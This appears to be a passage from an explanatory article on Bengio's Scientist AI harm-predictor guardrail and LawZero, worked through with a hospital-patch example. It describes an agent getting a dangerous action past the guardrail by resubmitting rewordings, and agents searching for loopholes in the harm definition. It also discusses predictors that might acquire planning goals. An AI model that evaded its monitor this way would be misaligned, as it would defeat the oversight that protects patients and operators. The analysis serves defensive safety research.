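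Suppose the patch is for a hospital's booking system, the harm is an outage of more than a day, and the threshold is 1%. The predictor estimates a risk of 0.4%, so the patch goes ahead. The table shows what happens over 200 patches like this one if the estimates are accurate, too low or too high.

| Estimates | Estimated risk | True risk | Decision | Expected outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.4% | 0.4% | Allow | 0.8 |
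| Five times too low | 0.4% | 2% | Allow | 4 |
| Five times too high | 2% | 0.4% | Block | None, but no patches either |

With accurate estimates, the chance of at least one outage is still 1 − 0.996<sup>200</sup> ≈ 55%, because a limit on each action's risk doesn't limit the total risk. With estimates that are five times too low, the chance is about 98%. The last row also shows a safety problem, because if the guardrail blocks everything, staff will probably raise the threshold or switch it off.

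Bengio and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold when the estimate itself is uncertain. If the predictor gives 0.4% but the risk could plausibly be between 0.1% and 1.6%, code that uses the upper figure will block the patch. The predictor averages over interpretations of the safety rule as well as over theories. If it gave 30% weight to a reading of "outage" that includes slow service, and the risk under that reading were 5%, that reading alone would add 0.3 × 0.05 = 1.5% to the estimate, enough to block the patch.

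The 2026 version compares acting with doing nothing, and blocks an action that raises the log-odds of harm, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), by more than a set amount. If the risk of an outage is 0.1% without the patch and 0.4% with it, the log-odds rise by about 1.39, so a limit of 1 would block a patch that the simple threshold allowed. If the risk without the patch is instead 1%, because the old software might fail, the same patch lowers the log-odds and passes.

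An agent can also find the guardrail's mistakes by trial and error. Suppose the guardrail would approve a dangerous patch in one of every 20 rewordings. If its mistakes are independent, an agent has a 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 64% chance of getting the patch through within 20 attempts. This is one reason for requiring the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. Limiting resubmissions with ordinary code would also help.

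In both papers, people rather than the predictor set the threshold and define harm. In practice, these decisions probably fall to whoever deploys the system, who also bears the consequences of blocked actions. Bengio and colleagues call defining harm a very difficult normative question and don't resolve it. They say a definition that held up against a system searching for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition can still be useful because it affects only the guardrail and never becomes a training target. That holds for the predictor, but an agent behind the guardrail may well search for actions that the definition misses.

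The six decisions depend heavily on what surrounds the predictor.

| Decision | Predictor answering a person | Predictor in a loop | Another agent behind the guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | The person | A line of text that somebody wrote | Whoever gave the agent its task |
| The next step | The person | Code, using the predictor's estimates | The agent |
| The instructions each reasoner gets | The person writes the question | A template | The agent; a template for the question about harm |
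| Which result is accepted | The person | Code, using the predictor's estimates | The agent |
| When to stop | The person | Code, using the predictor's estimates | The agent |
| What the system is permitted to do | Answer questions | Anything `run` can do | Code, using the predictor's estimates and a human threshold |

*AI Safety* treats the predictor as one component of a larger setup that also needs independent verification and operational controls. The patch example supports this, because the hospital could first try the patch on a copy of the system and keep the old version ready. Both precautions would work even if the 0.4% estimate were badly wrong.

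### Could a predictor acquire goals anyway?

Strong training might produce a network that plans internally, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer. A predictor has to model people who plan and deceive, so it needs some of the same mechanisms. Bengio and colleagues reply that a catastrophe would require the predictor to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that nothing in the training pushes it to do so.

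Rarity alone would prove little, because good predictors are also extremely rare among random networks and training finds them anyway. The paper therefore compares predictors with about the same training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the target. Its main result is

*P*(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* · *R*

where *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Those numbers are invented, and the paper doesn't measure either quantity. It assumes that *C* is limited and argues that consequence-invariance makes this plausible. Anyone who thinks that training tends to produce planners, even when nothing rewards planning, will reject that assumption, and the theorem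 gives them no reason to change their minds. The result also excludes harm from honest mistakes.

A small example in the paper shows what consequence-invariance does and doesn't exclude. A number moves one step left or right at a time. Any forecast of a right step between 25% and 75% comes true once published, so a predictor could steer the number by choosing its forecasts. Let *b*(*z*) be the forecast of a right step from position *z*, minus one half. Left and right are interchangeable in this world, so an invariant predictor must satisfy

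*b*(−*z*) = −*b*(*z*)

A predictor steering the number to 3 would need *b* to be positive at both −1 and 1, which breaks the rule, but steering to 0 needs *b* to be positive at −1 and negative at 1, which the rule permits. The protection therefore depends on the symmetries of the situation, a gap that Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. They also say that the formal requirement is hard to test from a system's behaviour.

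### Choosing experiments

Bengio and colleagues argue that designing good experiments doesn't require an agent, even though choosing what to observe next looks like an action, because the predictor's probabilities are enough. A standard method scores each experiment by how much its result should reduce uncertainty between theories. In the factory example, the 40–60 split between virus and fumes is 0.97 bits of uncertainty. Heating another batch and waiting to see whether anyone falls ill would remove about 0.25 bits on average.

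Code that ranked experiments only by information would put this above a harmless laboratory test worth 0.2 bits. Such a program is goal-directed by the paper's definition, because it favours outcomes with less uncertainty. The goal is in the ranking rule, so the predictor can remain free of goals. If a person reads the ranking and picks the laboratory test, the system is still only advising. If code runs whatever comes first, the system is again a loop that pursues a goal, now knowledge instead of revenue, and it needs the same guardrail.

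### Advice that changes what it predicts

A forecast can affect events unintentionally. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 50%, and a 95% chance if it is 50% or higher, because a high forecast makes depositors rush to withdraw their money. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen in a world where the predictor didn't exist or had no influence. This removes any way to steer events through the forecast, but the forecast may be wrong once people read it.

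The 2026 paper instead looks for a forecast *q* that is still correct after publication:

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(published forecast = *q*))

where *Q* is the predictor's estimate and "do" means that the forecast is set to *q* and its effects follow. For the bank, both 5% and 95% satisfy this equation, so honesty can't settle which one to publish. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the shell, under explicit rules that people can audit, such as taking the safer option. Publishing 5% is plainly better here, but the rule that picks it also determines whether the bank is likely to survive. The person who writes such a rule is making a decision for everyone who reads the forecast.

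The predictor's training addresses Yudkowsky's worry about explanations chosen for their effect on the user. Its explanations are statements that help to support the probability, and training penalises those that don't fit together, whatever a reader thinks of them. If that works, it removes one motive for manipulation. But *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, which classifies Scientist AI as a bounded service, warns of risks that need no motive: recommendations shape people's options and priorities, users may stop checking them, and slightly miscalibrated advice can do damage when many people follow it. The choice of questions also matters, because a manager who asks only whether a plan will raise profits can get a truthful answer without learning that the plan will also poison a river.

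### What LawZero has produced

Bengio announced LawZero on 3 June 2025, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. LawZero began with about $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, TRT World reported in *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Its first aim was to demonstrate the method so that donors, governments or AI companies would pay to train a system as large as the leading models.

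Its main public result since then is the mathematical argument of July 2026. That paper lists requirements for labelling sources but doesn't give a finished algorithm. It leaves to later work the testing of whether a predictor trained this way understands questions as people intend them, but suggests some tests, such as checking whether the system answers paraphrases consistently and keeps "X is true" separate from "somebody said X". Later the same month, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA, which it described as essential to training and evaluating core components at scale. LawZero doesn't appear to have published measurements from a trained Scientist AI or its guardrail, though it may have unreleased results.

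The full design also can't start from an existing language model, because the predictor would inherit the tendency to imitate people, which the labelling is meant to avoid. This makes it expensive to build a guardrail as capable as the agents now in use. The 2025 plan includes another guardrail, made by fine-tuning a leading model to generate explanations of what could go wrong. This could be ready much sooner but would offer weaker assurances, since the model judging the agent would have been trained on much the same text as the agent.
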